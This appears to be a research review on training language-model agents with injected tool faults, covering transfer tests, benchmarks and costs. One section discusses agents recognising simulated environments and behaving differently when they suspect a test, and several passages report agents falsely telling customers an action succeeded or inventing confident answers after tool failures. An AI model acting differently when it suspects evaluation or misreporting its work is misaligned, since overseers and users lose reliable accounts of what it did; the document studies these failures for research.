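Training a detector on images with random textures teaches it to ignore texture. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats each image as depending on a relevant property x, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property e, such as its texture. The paper states that if the correct answer y does not depend on e, training across random values of e encourages the model to disregard e.

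An expired login fails this test because it changes what the agent should do. An agent that learned to treat all error messages as noise would keep trying a login that can never work. The texture experiments therefore support training with typing errors, adverts and other clutter, but they provide little evidence about training with faults.

The customer's language is another variation of this kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite tests in which tools expected values in a fixed format, usually English, whatever language the customer used. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, largely because models copied Chinese words into the calls. The correct call was the same in both languages, so training with requests in many languages is a natural remedy.

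Random physics is a better model for faults, because friction, like a fault, changes the right action. A heavy puck needs a harder push, and the policy has to infer this from how the puck moves. Akkaya and colleagues showed that their robot hand adapted in a similar way. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took around four seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory halfway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. A separate program could use the memory to predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

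They also disabled a random joint, which is the closest robotic equivalent of a tool that stops working. The failure rate jumped and then fell as the hand adapted, although the hand never did as well as an undamaged one.

| Variation | Closest case in robotics | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, adverts, the customer's language | Texture | Ignore it |
| Failure rate, delay, length of an outage | Friction, delay | Estimate it and adjust |
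| One tool down for the whole rollout | Disabled joint | Use another route |
| Expired login, refused permission | No close match | Understand the message and act on it |

A language-model agent has the memory it needs for this, since it rereads its history before each action. But it has fewer observations to learn from. The hand received 12.5 a second, while the refund agent may make only ten calls in total. Explicit faults partly make up for this because one clear error message can identify the problem, but silent faults produce no such message.

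### Faults the agent cannot detect

A robot arm gets some evidence about friction from every push, but an agent that sees a stale "pending" status may get no evidence about where the order really stands. This happens if the lookup keeps returning the same old record and the customer does not know whether the parcel has arrived. The agent then reads the same text whether the order is pending or delivered, so no policy can be right in both cases. The same problem arises with a refund request that is either lost or delayed.

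If the two cases are equally common in training, the agent earns the same average reward by always refusing or always paying. Training may still settle on one of these by chance, and the agent then learns a habit unrelated to detecting faults. Developers can avoid this by making sure the agent can find out the truth from a second lookup, a delivery record or the customer. If they want to include cases with no such evidence, the verifier has to accept a third response, such as passing the case to a person.

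The problem also exists in robotics, where sensors can fail without warning. It did not arise in the experiments of Peng and colleagues because they varied conditions that the policy could usually detect through its own movements.

### Whether variety teaches a general habit

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that their robot hand learned to adapt because there were too many environments for the policy to memorise a solution to each, so it had to learn a method for finding out which one it was in. For the refund agent, that method would be to check doubtful results and confirm what happened before repeating an action.

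This explanation may fit language models less well. The hand's policy had a single memory layer of 1,024 units and faced continuous variation in many physical properties. An agent with billions of weights can easily memorise responses to nine kinds of fault, especially if each always uses the same wording. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, each kind of training example helped mainly on the matching test, which is what memorisation would produce. Zhou and colleagues' result with runtime errors is evidence against memorisation, since their training examples contained no runtime errors. More varied faults should favour the general habit, but nobody knows how much variety a large model would need.

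### Recognising an artificial fault

An agent that can identify its environment can also identify a simulator. It could learn one response to injected faults and another to faults that look real. This would not reduce its reward in training, where every fault comes from the injector, but its good responses to faults might not appear in deployment.

Agents sometimes notice that an environment is artificial. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents weigh honesty, confidentiality and task completion, has a category for agents that treat their environment as simulated. Most of these agents noticed that the clock moved forward with each tool call. Others wondered whether a timestamp was fake. The virtual clocks that make delayed faults easy to simulate could give agents the same clue.

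Language models may rarely recognize that they are in a simulation or a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, the models rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs. Their visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn tasks and 6% of hazardous multi-step ones. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the suspicion may not have caused the difference. An agent can also react to a clue without mentioning it.

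Both studies looked at whole environments during testing, not at single faults during training. A timeout is also easier to fake than a whole office or kitchen, because a real one is little more than a line of text. The greater risk is probably that the agent will recognise injected faults by their pattern, such as an outage that always ends on the third attempt. Varying the patterns would make the faults harder to recognise, and replaying real outages would show whether the agent behaves differently when the fault is genuine.

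## Does training on injected faults help with faults never seen

Only tests on unfamiliar faults can show whether an agent has learned more than the patterns in the faults injected during training. Most published tests use faults that differ only slightly from the training ones.

### A ladder of tests

The table below orders the possible tests roughly by their distance from training. The examples assume that the refund agent trained on lookup timeouts.

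| Test | Example | Published evidence on trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a trained fault | A lookup times out in a new customer's task | Several studies, mostly with clear gains |
| New kind of fault | The lookup returns a stale status | Small gains for a three-billion-parameter model (Zhou and colleagues) |
| New domain | A timeout while changing a flight | Gains of 2.7 and 1.5 points (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues) |
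| Different injector | Another team's program produces the faults | A large gain, much of it in general skill (*Agent-Reflex*) |
| Recorded production incident | A replay of a real outage | No published comparison |
| Live deployment | Real customers and real faults | No controlled comparison |

The order is only approximate. An agent may find a timeout in an airline's system easier to handle than a stale status in the shop where it trained.

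Most of the evidence belongs in the first row. The main test of Bench2Robust uses new tasks, but the same program injects the same nine kinds of fault as in training. NoisyAgent belongs there too, because Chen, Cai and colleagues trained it on nearly the same kinds of tool noise as in AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark they tested it on. Several researchers worked on both projects. Meituan also trained and tested its model on the same broad types of noise. The experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't fit in any row, because they injected faults only in training.

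Changing how often a fault occurs is a useful check, though it doesn't make the fault a new one. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues compared their trained model, with its recovery memory in the prompt, to the untrained model without the memory. The trained model led by 22.2 points when 40% of calls had a fault, and by 9.0 points when 5% did, which is probably closer to ordinary operation.

### Runtime errors that were absent from training

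Zhou and colleagues planned from the start to test on a kind of fault absent from training. Their method, ToolRL-DR, modifies ToolRL, which trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,000 clean examples and rewards correct tool names and parameters. They kept ToolRL's code and settings but replaced the clean examples with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from 16 kinds of perturbation. Four kinds alter the wording of requests or tool descriptions, six add a confusing second tool, and six add misleading names or notes about cost and speed.

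All 16 are static, meaning they can be written into an example before training begins. Zhou and colleagues left out of training runtime errors, which appear only after the model has made a call, and predicted that the method would not help with them.

They then tested the model on six runtime errors, including timeouts, rate limits and expired logins, with 199 tasks for each. The first call always failed, and the model had one more turn to make the correct call.

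| Training of the 3B model | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with runtime errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Perturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues report that perturbed training closed about 27% of the performance gap left by clean training. But the remaining gap was only slightly smaller than the starting model's, so the 27% mostly reflects the harm that clean training caused.

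The results are somewhat better when measured by accuracy. Under runtime errors, the model trained on perturbed examples was 8.9 points more accurate than the one trained on clean examples. About 4.8 of those points recover accuracy lost in clean training, and the other 4.1 are an improvement on the starting model. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the drop differed significantly from the clean-trained model's, but not from the starting model's. The 4.1-point gain could therefore be partly chance, although the model trained on the half-and-half mixture did slightly better still.

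Clean training with ordinary ToolRL also lowered accuracy under runtime errors for two other models in the benchmark. Accuracy fell from 36.8% to 32.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 34.3% to 33.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, while both models improved by more than ten points without errors. An experiment that compares fault training only with clean training can therefore report a large gain for an agent that is barely more robust than it was before training.

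### More retries, and more wrong calls

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more persistent habit of retrying. Their counts of failures support this:

| Result after a runtime error | Clean training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The model trained on perturbed examples gave up 140 fewer times, making 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. In this test, a wrong call and no call both score zero, but in a real shop, giving up sends the customer to a human, while a wrong call could refund the wrong order.

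The test measures little besides persistence, because the second call never fails. When the same timeout could recur up to three times, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. These figures appear to be for the clean-trained model. Zhou and colleagues also point out that in their single-turn tasks, errors can't build up and the agent can't ask the user what to do.

A second test of transfer held out misleading tool names and notes. One model trained on the other ten static kinds of perturbation, and another trained on all 16, with the same number of examples and updates.

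| Training | Accuracy with misleading names and notes |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 16.2% |
| Clean examples | 18.8% |
| Other kinds of perturbation only | 23.0% |
| Other kinds and misleading metadata | 30.3% |

Here the clean-trained model was slightly better than the starting model, so the improvement to 23.0% cannot be the repair of earlier damage. The last row also shows how much the agent could have gained from training on the fault itself. A simple measure of transfer is

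T = (A_held-out − A_clean) / (A_included − A_clean),

where each A is accuracy on the fault in question, after training that left it out, after clean training and after training that included it. In this case T = (23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) ≈ 37%. Training on other perturbations achieved a little over a third of what direct training did. The 95% interval for the 4.2-point gain runs from 1.6 to 6.8 points, but it reflects only the choice of test tasks. A second training run might have produced a different gain.

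These are the most direct results on unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, and both suggest that some robustness transfers. Neither involves silent faults, such as stale data, or agents that must continue a long task after the fault.

### New domains and another team's noise

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found gains in new domains that are too small to support a firm conclusion. Their 1.5-point gain on the Berkeley leaderboard's 200 tasks amounts to three tasks, and they found no gain beyond the noise on telephone-support tasks.

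*Agent-Reflex* presents its results on AgentNoiseBench as "Generalization of Agent-Reflex to Unseen Perturbations". This description is partly justified, because the agent was tested in different simulated services from the ones it trained in, and the noise came from another team's program.

However, the faults in training overlap with those in the benchmark. All eight error families in training are failed calls, which are also one of the benchmark's five kinds of tool noise. The other four, which Wang, Chen and colleagues describe as incomplete, wrong, misleading and irrelevant results, are better candidates for unseen faults, because the training injector never returned anything that looked valid. The user noise is partly new. The agent had practised with customers who corrected it, sometimes wrongly, but not with customers who made contradictory requests or suddenly changed topic.

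The published scores average over all five kinds of tool noise, so they cannot show whether the agent improved on the ones it had not seen in training. On τ²-bench, the trained agent kept roughly 62% of its clean score under tool noise, compared with 54% for the untrained model. Separate scores for each kind of noise would make this test much more informative.

### Whether the agent could have found the fault

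A silent fault is a fair test only if the agent has some way to discover it. *SSCBench* examines this condition using 120 cases from τ-bench's retail and airline domains, with five agents and 1,191 rollouts containing injected faults.

Suppose the airline's update tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. Three rollouts with this same fault can differ in whether and when the agent checks the booking. If the agent checks before telling the customer that the flight has been moved, it can avoid the mistake. If it checks only afterwards, it finds the evidence too late, and if it never checks, it has no evidence that the update failed.

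SSCBench calls an observation counterevidence if it comes from a reliable source that the injector has not altered and is enough to contradict the false result. Let T_E be the step at which the agent has read the counterevidence and T_S the step at which it first uses the affected fact. A claim that the agent ignored contrary evidence requires

T_E < T_S.

Before accepting a case, the researchers check that some permitted sequence of calls would satisfy this condition. They then record whether each rollout actually did. For the update that silently fails, the agents differed enormously:

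| Agent | Saw the evidence in time | Saw it too late | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 101 of 141 rollouts across the five agents, the agent relied on the false report of success. It had seen the unchanged booking in time in only 17 of those 101, saw it too late in 27, and never saw it in 57. Most of these failures happened because the agent didn't check the booking in time, so training that encourages agents to check their work could prevent many of them. The interface also included a cue to read the booking back. When the researchers removed it, the number of rollouts in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

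Agents sometimes accept a false value even when the same result contains evidence against it. In another set of cases, the injector moved a return flight to an earlier date but left the outbound flight in the result, so the two dates contradicted each other. All 149 rollouts accepted the false date.

The study also separates preventing an error from revising it later. Twenty-seven agents gave the customer false information before learning that the booking had not changed. Of these, 26 then stopped claiming success, but changing their account does not repair any harm the false information caused.

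A transfer experiment should include only faults that the agent could discover, and should compare agents on all of those cases. Comparing only the rollouts in which the agent saw the evidence can mislead, because training may change how often it looks. Suppose an untrained agent checks 20 of 100 suspicious results and avoids the error in 15 of those. After training, it checks 80 and avoids the error in 52. Its success rate among checked results has fallen from 75% to 65%, but it avoids more than three times as many errors.

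### A sound transfer experiment

An experiment on transfer needs to hold out whole families of faults that require different responses from the faults used in training. Training on timeouts and testing on rate limits shows little, because waiting and retrying often works for both. Lost confirmations are a harder test, because a learned habit of retrying can make the agent worse at them by leading it to repeat an action that already succeeded. The verifier has to be able to detect the repeated action.

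Each family of faults also needs its own score, because a single average would hide a gain on one and a loss on another. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents on nine kinds of fault in an environment with a real file system and database. Between 6% and 26% of rollouts with faults, depending on the agent, ended with a confident invented answer. Partial data led agents to invent answers in up to 38% of cases, while outright denials mostly led them to admit failure.

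With five families, the experiment would compare the same starting model under these conditions:

1. No further training, with and without ordinary retry code around the tools.
2. Training on the same tasks without faults.
3. Training on four of the families, repeated so that each family is the held-out one once.
4. Training on all five families.

Comparing the trained agent with the untrained model would show whether fault training adds robustness or only avoids damage, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Comparing it with the retry code would show whether it has learned anything a few lines of software could not do. The last condition gives the A_included term in the transfer formula.

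*PAIR* (2026) rotated held-out kinds in this way, but the model it trained scores agents' work and is not itself an agent. It trained part of this model on three of four kinds of error and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this with two kinds held out. Compared with training on all four, the AUROC (the chance of ranking a good example above a bad one) fell by at most 0.025 with one kind held out and 0.032 with two. Two of the kinds had only 22 and 10 bad examples in the test. An agent might also transfer less well, because recovering from an error takes more than recognising it.

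*Luck Is Not Skill* comes closest to a sound design for an agent. It trains a two-billion-parameter agent with 13 tools in a simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible calls have one of five kinds of fault. Two other kinds, a missing field in a result and a timeout after the action has taken effect, appear only in the test. The author registered the main hypotheses in advance, used three training seeds and gave the fault-trained groups equal numbers of rollouts. The experiment is mainly about whether rollouts of the same task should share their faults, so the test on unseen faults checks whether sharing deprives the agent of useful variety.

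Giving each condition the same number of rollouts doesn't fully match compute, because retries make rollouts with faults longer and so give the fault-trained agent more text to learn from. Researchers can add clean rollouts to the other condition until the amounts of text match, or run the comparison twice, once matched by rollouts and once by text.

Suppose scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of three points. With three runs per condition, the standard error of a difference is 3 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.4 points, and a difference must reach about seven points to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the gains in this section are smaller. Even three runs per condition would require 21 training runs in the design above: 15 with a family held out, three clean and three with every family.

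**Fault schedules.** *Luck Is Not Skill* ties its faults to particular tools and records, and every agent in the test faces the same schedules. The study divides the variation in reward on a task into a part that the schedule explains, σ²_env, and the rest, σ²_pol. With K schedules and M attempts under each, the variance of the average reward is

σ²_env / K + σ²_pol / (K × M).

Suppose an agent completes half of its attempts at a task, and differences between fault schedules account for 40% of the variance in outcomes. The variance is then 0.10 between schedules (σ²_env) and 0.15 within a schedule (σ²_pol). Sixteen attempts under one schedule estimate the agent's completion rate with a standard error of 33 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points if each attempt uses a different schedule.

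Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks with no injected faults. When researchers rerun those tasks, it fails 30 with a fault injected and 12 without one. The fault therefore explains only about 18 of the 30 failures. Recordings like those in *AgentCheck* make such comparisons easier.

The researchers would also need to confirm that each fault occurred, include some tasks that are impossible to finish, and count needless checks and handovers on tasks without faults. Otherwise, an agent that distrusted every result might look robust.

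### Evidence from production

No published study appears to compare a fault-trained agent with an otherwise identical agent on recorded incidents or live traffic. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the failures in their study are "simulated rather than incident-derived". Related work on real faults doesn't test this kind of training.

Some benchmarks contain faults that nobody injected. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that MCP-Atlas runs its tasks on production servers, which impose real rate limits and return mismatched data formats. An easy next step would be to compare a fault-trained agent with a clean-trained one on such a benchmark. Because real faults can't be reproduced on demand, the two agents would have to run at the same time, and they would still encounter somewhat different faults.

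Recorded incidents could also supply realistic faults for a test. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in a production agent system and publishes 22 incident reports. However, the reports cover only that system, and the study does not test whether training prevents such failures.

*Chronicle* (2026) turns recorded failures into tests that developers can rerun to check repairs to the software around an agent. It replays some steps from the record and runs new code at the others. A full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times out of 20. A retrained agent may make calls that are not in the record, so testing one would require rebuilding enough of the failed service to respond to any reasonable call.

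The closest thing to evidence from a deployed model is OpenAI's monitoring of gpt-5-thinking and o3 in conversations representative of production use. OpenAI also reports that gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle in coding tasks. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training with broken tools, and they measure honesty about failure rather than recovery from it. The monitoring also covered all kinds of conversation, most of which probably involved no broken tool.

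Companies have the means to run better tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often it would produce disallowed content, using prompts that resembled real traffic with identifying details removed. To test tool faults in a similar way, a company could select past conversations in which a tool failed, rebuild the state of the tool's service, and let both versions of the agent continue from there.

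A live trial would assign customers at random to one version of the agent or the other. Most conversations contain no fault, so comparing overall success rates would require a very large sample. Suppose 2% of conversations meet a fault, training raises recovery in those from 50% to 60%, and both versions complete 80% of the rest. Overall success then rises by only 0.2 percentage points, and the trial would need about 640,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the company logged the faults and compared only the affected conversations, it would need about 380 of those per version, which would take roughly 19,000 conversations per version to collect.

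That shortcut works only if both versions are equally likely to encounter a fault. An agent that checks everything twice makes more calls and so encounters more faults, many of them harmless. The company could avoid this bias by using the service's own records, rather than the errors the agent saw, to select conversations that began during an outage.

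## What fault-injecting environments cost to build and run

The cost of training on faults depends heavily on the environment a developer starts with. A language model can write a simple environment for less than a dollar, while a faithful copy of a complex commercial product can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Adding faults requires more engineering work and makes rollouts longer, and measuring whether the faults helped requires more training runs.

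### What developers pay for environments

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a very complex software-engineering task can cost $20,000. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

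Generated environments are far cheaper. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments, each with a database and ten tasks. The environments had 35 tools on average, and the model fees came to $0.57 per environment. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 per environment, and *ToolHazard* (2026), which generates environments for security training, reports $0.59.

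Cheap environments contain many bugs. A bug that blocks a task is in effect a permanent fault, but it is unintended and unlogged. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reviewed 100 of the environments that Wang, Xu and colleagues generated and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked, compared with 57.1% and 46.8% in EnvScaler's environments.

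### How Meituan builds and runs its environments

Meituan generated the environments for its LongCat model automatically:

1. Starting from a description of a domain, a program designs the tools and the database they share.
2. It writes the code, runs unit tests and has a debugging agent fix mistakes. More than 95% of the designs become working tools.
3. It maps which tools depend on which. Each domain has more than 60 tools.
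4. It picks a chain of tools, fills the database with the records they need and writes a task that the chain can solve.
5. It adds other tools, but only if the environment already contains everything they depend on. Each finished environment has at least 20 tools.

The restriction in step 5 keeps training from discouraging correct decisions. Suppose the program gave the refund agent a tool for listing payments but created no payment records. An agent that sensibly used the tool would fail and go unrewarded. Fallback tools for fault training must likewise provide the same facts as the tools they replace, so that an agent can switch to them and still complete the task.

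Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments on about 400 machines, or roughly 80 per machine. At this scale, slow tools can leave accelerators idle. Suppose 5% of rollouts take five minutes and the rest take one. If the trainer waits for a batch of 64 to finish, there is a 96% chance that it will have to wait the full five minutes. Meituan's system therefore processes each rollout separately and starts updating the model as soon as enough have finished. It runs two to four times as fast as training that waits for whole batches.

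Perturbed rollouts tend to take longer, so a trainer that uses whichever rollouts finish first will use fewer perturbed ones than planned, and those it does use will more often come from an older version of the agent. Meituan has a similar problem with slow domains and starts extra rollouts in them to keep the mixture balanced. A trainer could likewise start extra perturbed rollouts.

### What faults add to the work

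An injection layer can reuse most of its code across environments, but its faults have to be matched to each environment's tools. A tool that needs no login shouldn't return a login error, so the injector in *Agent-Reflex* draws only from faults compatible with the tool the agent called. With eight error families and 35 tools, one environment has 280 error-tool combinations to accept or reject.

Reward code may also need changes. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support training environment at Uber that includes a refund tool. Part of its reward falls as more of the agent's calls return errors. This is reasonable when the agent caused the errors, but it would also penalise the agent for injected errors. The reward also penalises repeating an identical call that has already succeeded, which would discourage the agent from repeating a lookup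 and discovering that a "pending" status is out of date. The environment includes some deliberate failures, but Uber's developers list automatic failure injection as future work.

Snapshots take little time and storage if one small database holds the whole state. The databases that Wang, Xu and colleagues generated average 129 records, so a program can copy a whole database almost instantly. A coding environment is harder to save because its state includes files and running programs.

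Model-written faults are cheap too. The closest published price is ToolHazard's $0.05 for each attack that a model plants in an environment.

Showing that a perturbed task still has a solution can cost much more. A program can replay the stored solution, but if the fault blocks it, someone has to find another. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want agents to complete a task at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a model needs 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. If the fault halves that rate, the model needs about 230.

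### A worked budget

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the compute cost of a task by multiplying 64 rollouts by 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, which gives $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They conclude that laboratories should also pay more for tasks, but their company, Mechanize, builds training environments and would benefit if laboratories did.

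The budget below extends their formula to a run with faults. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent attempts 1,000 tasks 64 times each, and half of the rollouts contain faults.
- A clean rollout uses 20,000 tokens for a short customer-service task and 500,000 for a long coding task.
- Tokens cost $15 per million, and rereading the history is free.
- In a perturbed rollout, each call fails 20% of the time and the agent repeats it until it works. The number of calls rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.2), so these rollouts are 25% longer.
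- A model writes five faulty versions of each task at $0.05 each.
- One version in ten blocks the stored solution, and a model makes 20 attempts to find another, each costing as much as a clean rollout.
- One engineer spends six weeks on the injection layer, fallback tools and snapshots, at $5,000 a week.
- To find out whether the faults helped, the developer trains three agents with faults and three without. Each agent then attempts 400 new tasks eight times, four with faults and four without.

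| Item | Short tasks | Long coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One training run without faults | $19,200 | $480,000 |
| Longer rollouts because of faults | $2,400 | $60,000 |
| Model-written faults | $250 | $250 |
| Search for new solutions | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| Engineering | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Five more training runs | $100,800 | $2,520,000 |
| Tests of all six agents | $6,480 | $162,000 |
| Total | $162,130 | $3,327,250 |

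The recovery calls add only 12.5% to a training run. The largest cost is repetition, which a developer can skip only by trusting that the method works. Repeated tests are also hard to avoid. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many of the reported gains from fault training are no larger than that.

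Searching for new solutions seems poor value for a single training run. Each faulty version appears in only about six rollouts, so 20 attempts to solve it cost two and a half times as much as training on it. The search is more worthwhile if the developer will reuse the tasks, or if impossible tasks would distort the reward.

The 25% increase in rollout length is uncertain. In Bench2Robust, the untrained model took 13% fewer steps with faults because it often gave up. After NoisyAgent training, an agent made 70% more calls on noisy retail tasks than on clean ones, so recovery probably becomes more expensive as the agent learns to persist. With a 70% increase, the extra length would cost $6,720 for the short tasks instead of $2,400.

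The price per token is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues based their $15 figure on Grok 4's public price in August 2025, and a laboratory's own costs are probably lower. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout, compared with $7.50 in the budget. It puts the total cost of a difficult coding task at $10 to $1,000, which one commenter thought was ten to a hundred times too low. The ratios between the compute items are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

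The table leaves out the cost of the environment itself. At the prices Barber and Denain report, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. With the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, the same number would cost about $57 in model fees, not counting the work of finding the bugs.

### Faults that nobody injected

Training environments, which run in isolated compartments called containers, also break by accident. Machines run out of memory, networks fail, and containers crash. If a crash ends a rollout, the verifier may record a failure that the agent did not cause.

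Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how often infrastructure errors occur in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts when the system stopped any container that exceeded the recommended resources, 2.1% when the limit was three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% when there was no limit.

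The success rate rose by six points between the strictest setting and no limit, but fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, extra memory let the agent use approaches it otherwise couldn't, such as installing large software packages. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

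These are tests, but the same crashes would do more lasting damage in training. Suppose the agent would complete a task in all 64 rollouts, but four of them crash. With GRPO, each of the 60 successes gets an advantage of +0.26 and each crashed rollout gets −3.87. The agent should learn nothing from a task it always completes, but this update strongly discourages whatever it did in the four crashed rollouts. Even if only 0.5% of rollouts crash, 27% of groups of 64 will contain at least one crash.

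The log has to distinguish accidental faults from injected ones. A trainer should usually discard or rerun a rollout that a machine failure ended, but keep one with an injected timeout, since the agent is supposed to recover from the timeout. The error message may not show which kind of fault occurred, so the injection layer should give each planned fault an identifier that the agent cannot see. The trainer can then treat any error without an identifier as suspect.

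Wang, Xu and colleagues use a language model to judge each rollout, with "Environment Error" as one possible verdict. About 4% of rollouts had such errors during training, but the published reward formula gives these rollouts a reward of 0, the same as for a mistake by the agent. With injected faults, such a judge would also need the injector's log. Otherwise it could classify a timeout that the agent should have handled as an environment error.

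Discarding every crashed rollout would also be a mistake. Some agents run out of memory because they start a wasteful program, and they never learn to avoid the waste if the trainer always discards those rollouts. Wang, Xu and colleagues say that most of their environment errors were internal errors triggered by particular agent behaviours. The log therefore needs to record memory use and the agent's last action as well as the crash.

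### Executable tools or simulated ones

A language model can simulate the tools' responses instead of the environment running their code. Adding a fault may then take only a sentence in the simulator's prompt, and *CM2* (2026) describes synthetic edge cases as a benefit of simulated tools. However, the simulator must generate a response to every call. If each response in the short-task budget uses 500 tokens at the same price, simulation adds $4,800 to a training run, twice the cost of the recovery calls.

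The savings are greatest when the real environment is slow or hard to reset. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a simulator trained on recorded interactions. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, training in DreamGym took between a fifth and a third of the computing and rollout time needed in the real environment, although the best agent completed only 14.5% of the tasks. In WebShop, an eight-billion-parameter agent that trained only in DreamGym succeeded 63.9% of the time. The same model reached 65.0% after 80,000 real interactions, and 75.0% after DreamGym training followed by 5,000 real ones.

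The main risk is that the simulator invents facts. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, where a model asked for a customer's details didn't have the record and made up an email address, a date of birth and other plausible details. This does no harm for an email address if the simulator keeps using the same one, but an invented refund status can change which action is correct.

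*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models simulate tools when they are given the full database and the tool's code. The models left the database correct at least 99% of the time when a call should change nothing, but got the new state completely right in only 10% to 23% of cases when a call should change something. The test is strict, since one wrong field counts as a failure, and some fields, such as the time of an update, depend on when the code runs. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning.

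Language models simulating the environment often sent the agent the right message even when they got the database wrong. GLM-5, for example, wrote exactly the right message for 82% of state-changing calls but produced the right state for only 21%. In fault training, an error like this would be an accidental silent fault, missing from the injector's log.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared agents trained on the same tasks and tools, with either real code or GPT-5 producing the tools' results.

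| Model | Test | Before training | Simulated tools | Executable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Berkeley leaderboard | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Berkeley leaderboard | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Berkeley leaderboard | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

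Agents trained with executable tools did better than those trained with simulated tools in all six comparisons. In three of the six, training with simulated tools left the agent worse than before training. Executable tools also gave better results on a third benchmark, MCP-Universe, at every model size.

Li, Inan and colleagues found the opposite on office tasks that involve two applications. Training with simulated tools led to a success rate of 64.7%, compared with 60.8% for training in the real environment. The scores are consistent with a test of 51 tasks, so the difference may be only two tasks. The researchers attribute it to the simulator's more helpful error messages. When the agent scheduled a meeting badly, for instance, the simulator explained that the meeting overlapped with lunch, while the real environment returned a fixed failure message. This helpfulness is a drawback for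 fault training, because many real services return little more than an error code.

None of these comparisons injected faults. Developers can also have ordinary code run the tools and keep the database while a language model writes only the text of the faults. The faults still vary, and the verifier has a reliable final state to check.

### Cheaper ways to handle the same faults

Retry code around the agent takes a few days to write and can save money when the agent is in use. In the short-task budget, a retry by the agent uses 2,000 tokens and costs 3 cents, while a retry by ordinary code uses no tokens. The code still needs idempotency keys or a rule against repeating payments.

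Recovery instructions in the prompt cost almost nothing to write, but they add to the cost of every conversation. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the agent rereads them before each of ten calls, and input costs $3 per million tokens, they add 3 cents per conversation. In the budget, adding faults to one training run on the short tasks costs $35,650, excluding the extra runs and tests. That would pay for the instructions in about 1.2 million conversations, or about 12 million if the model's provider charges a tenth of the price for repeated text.

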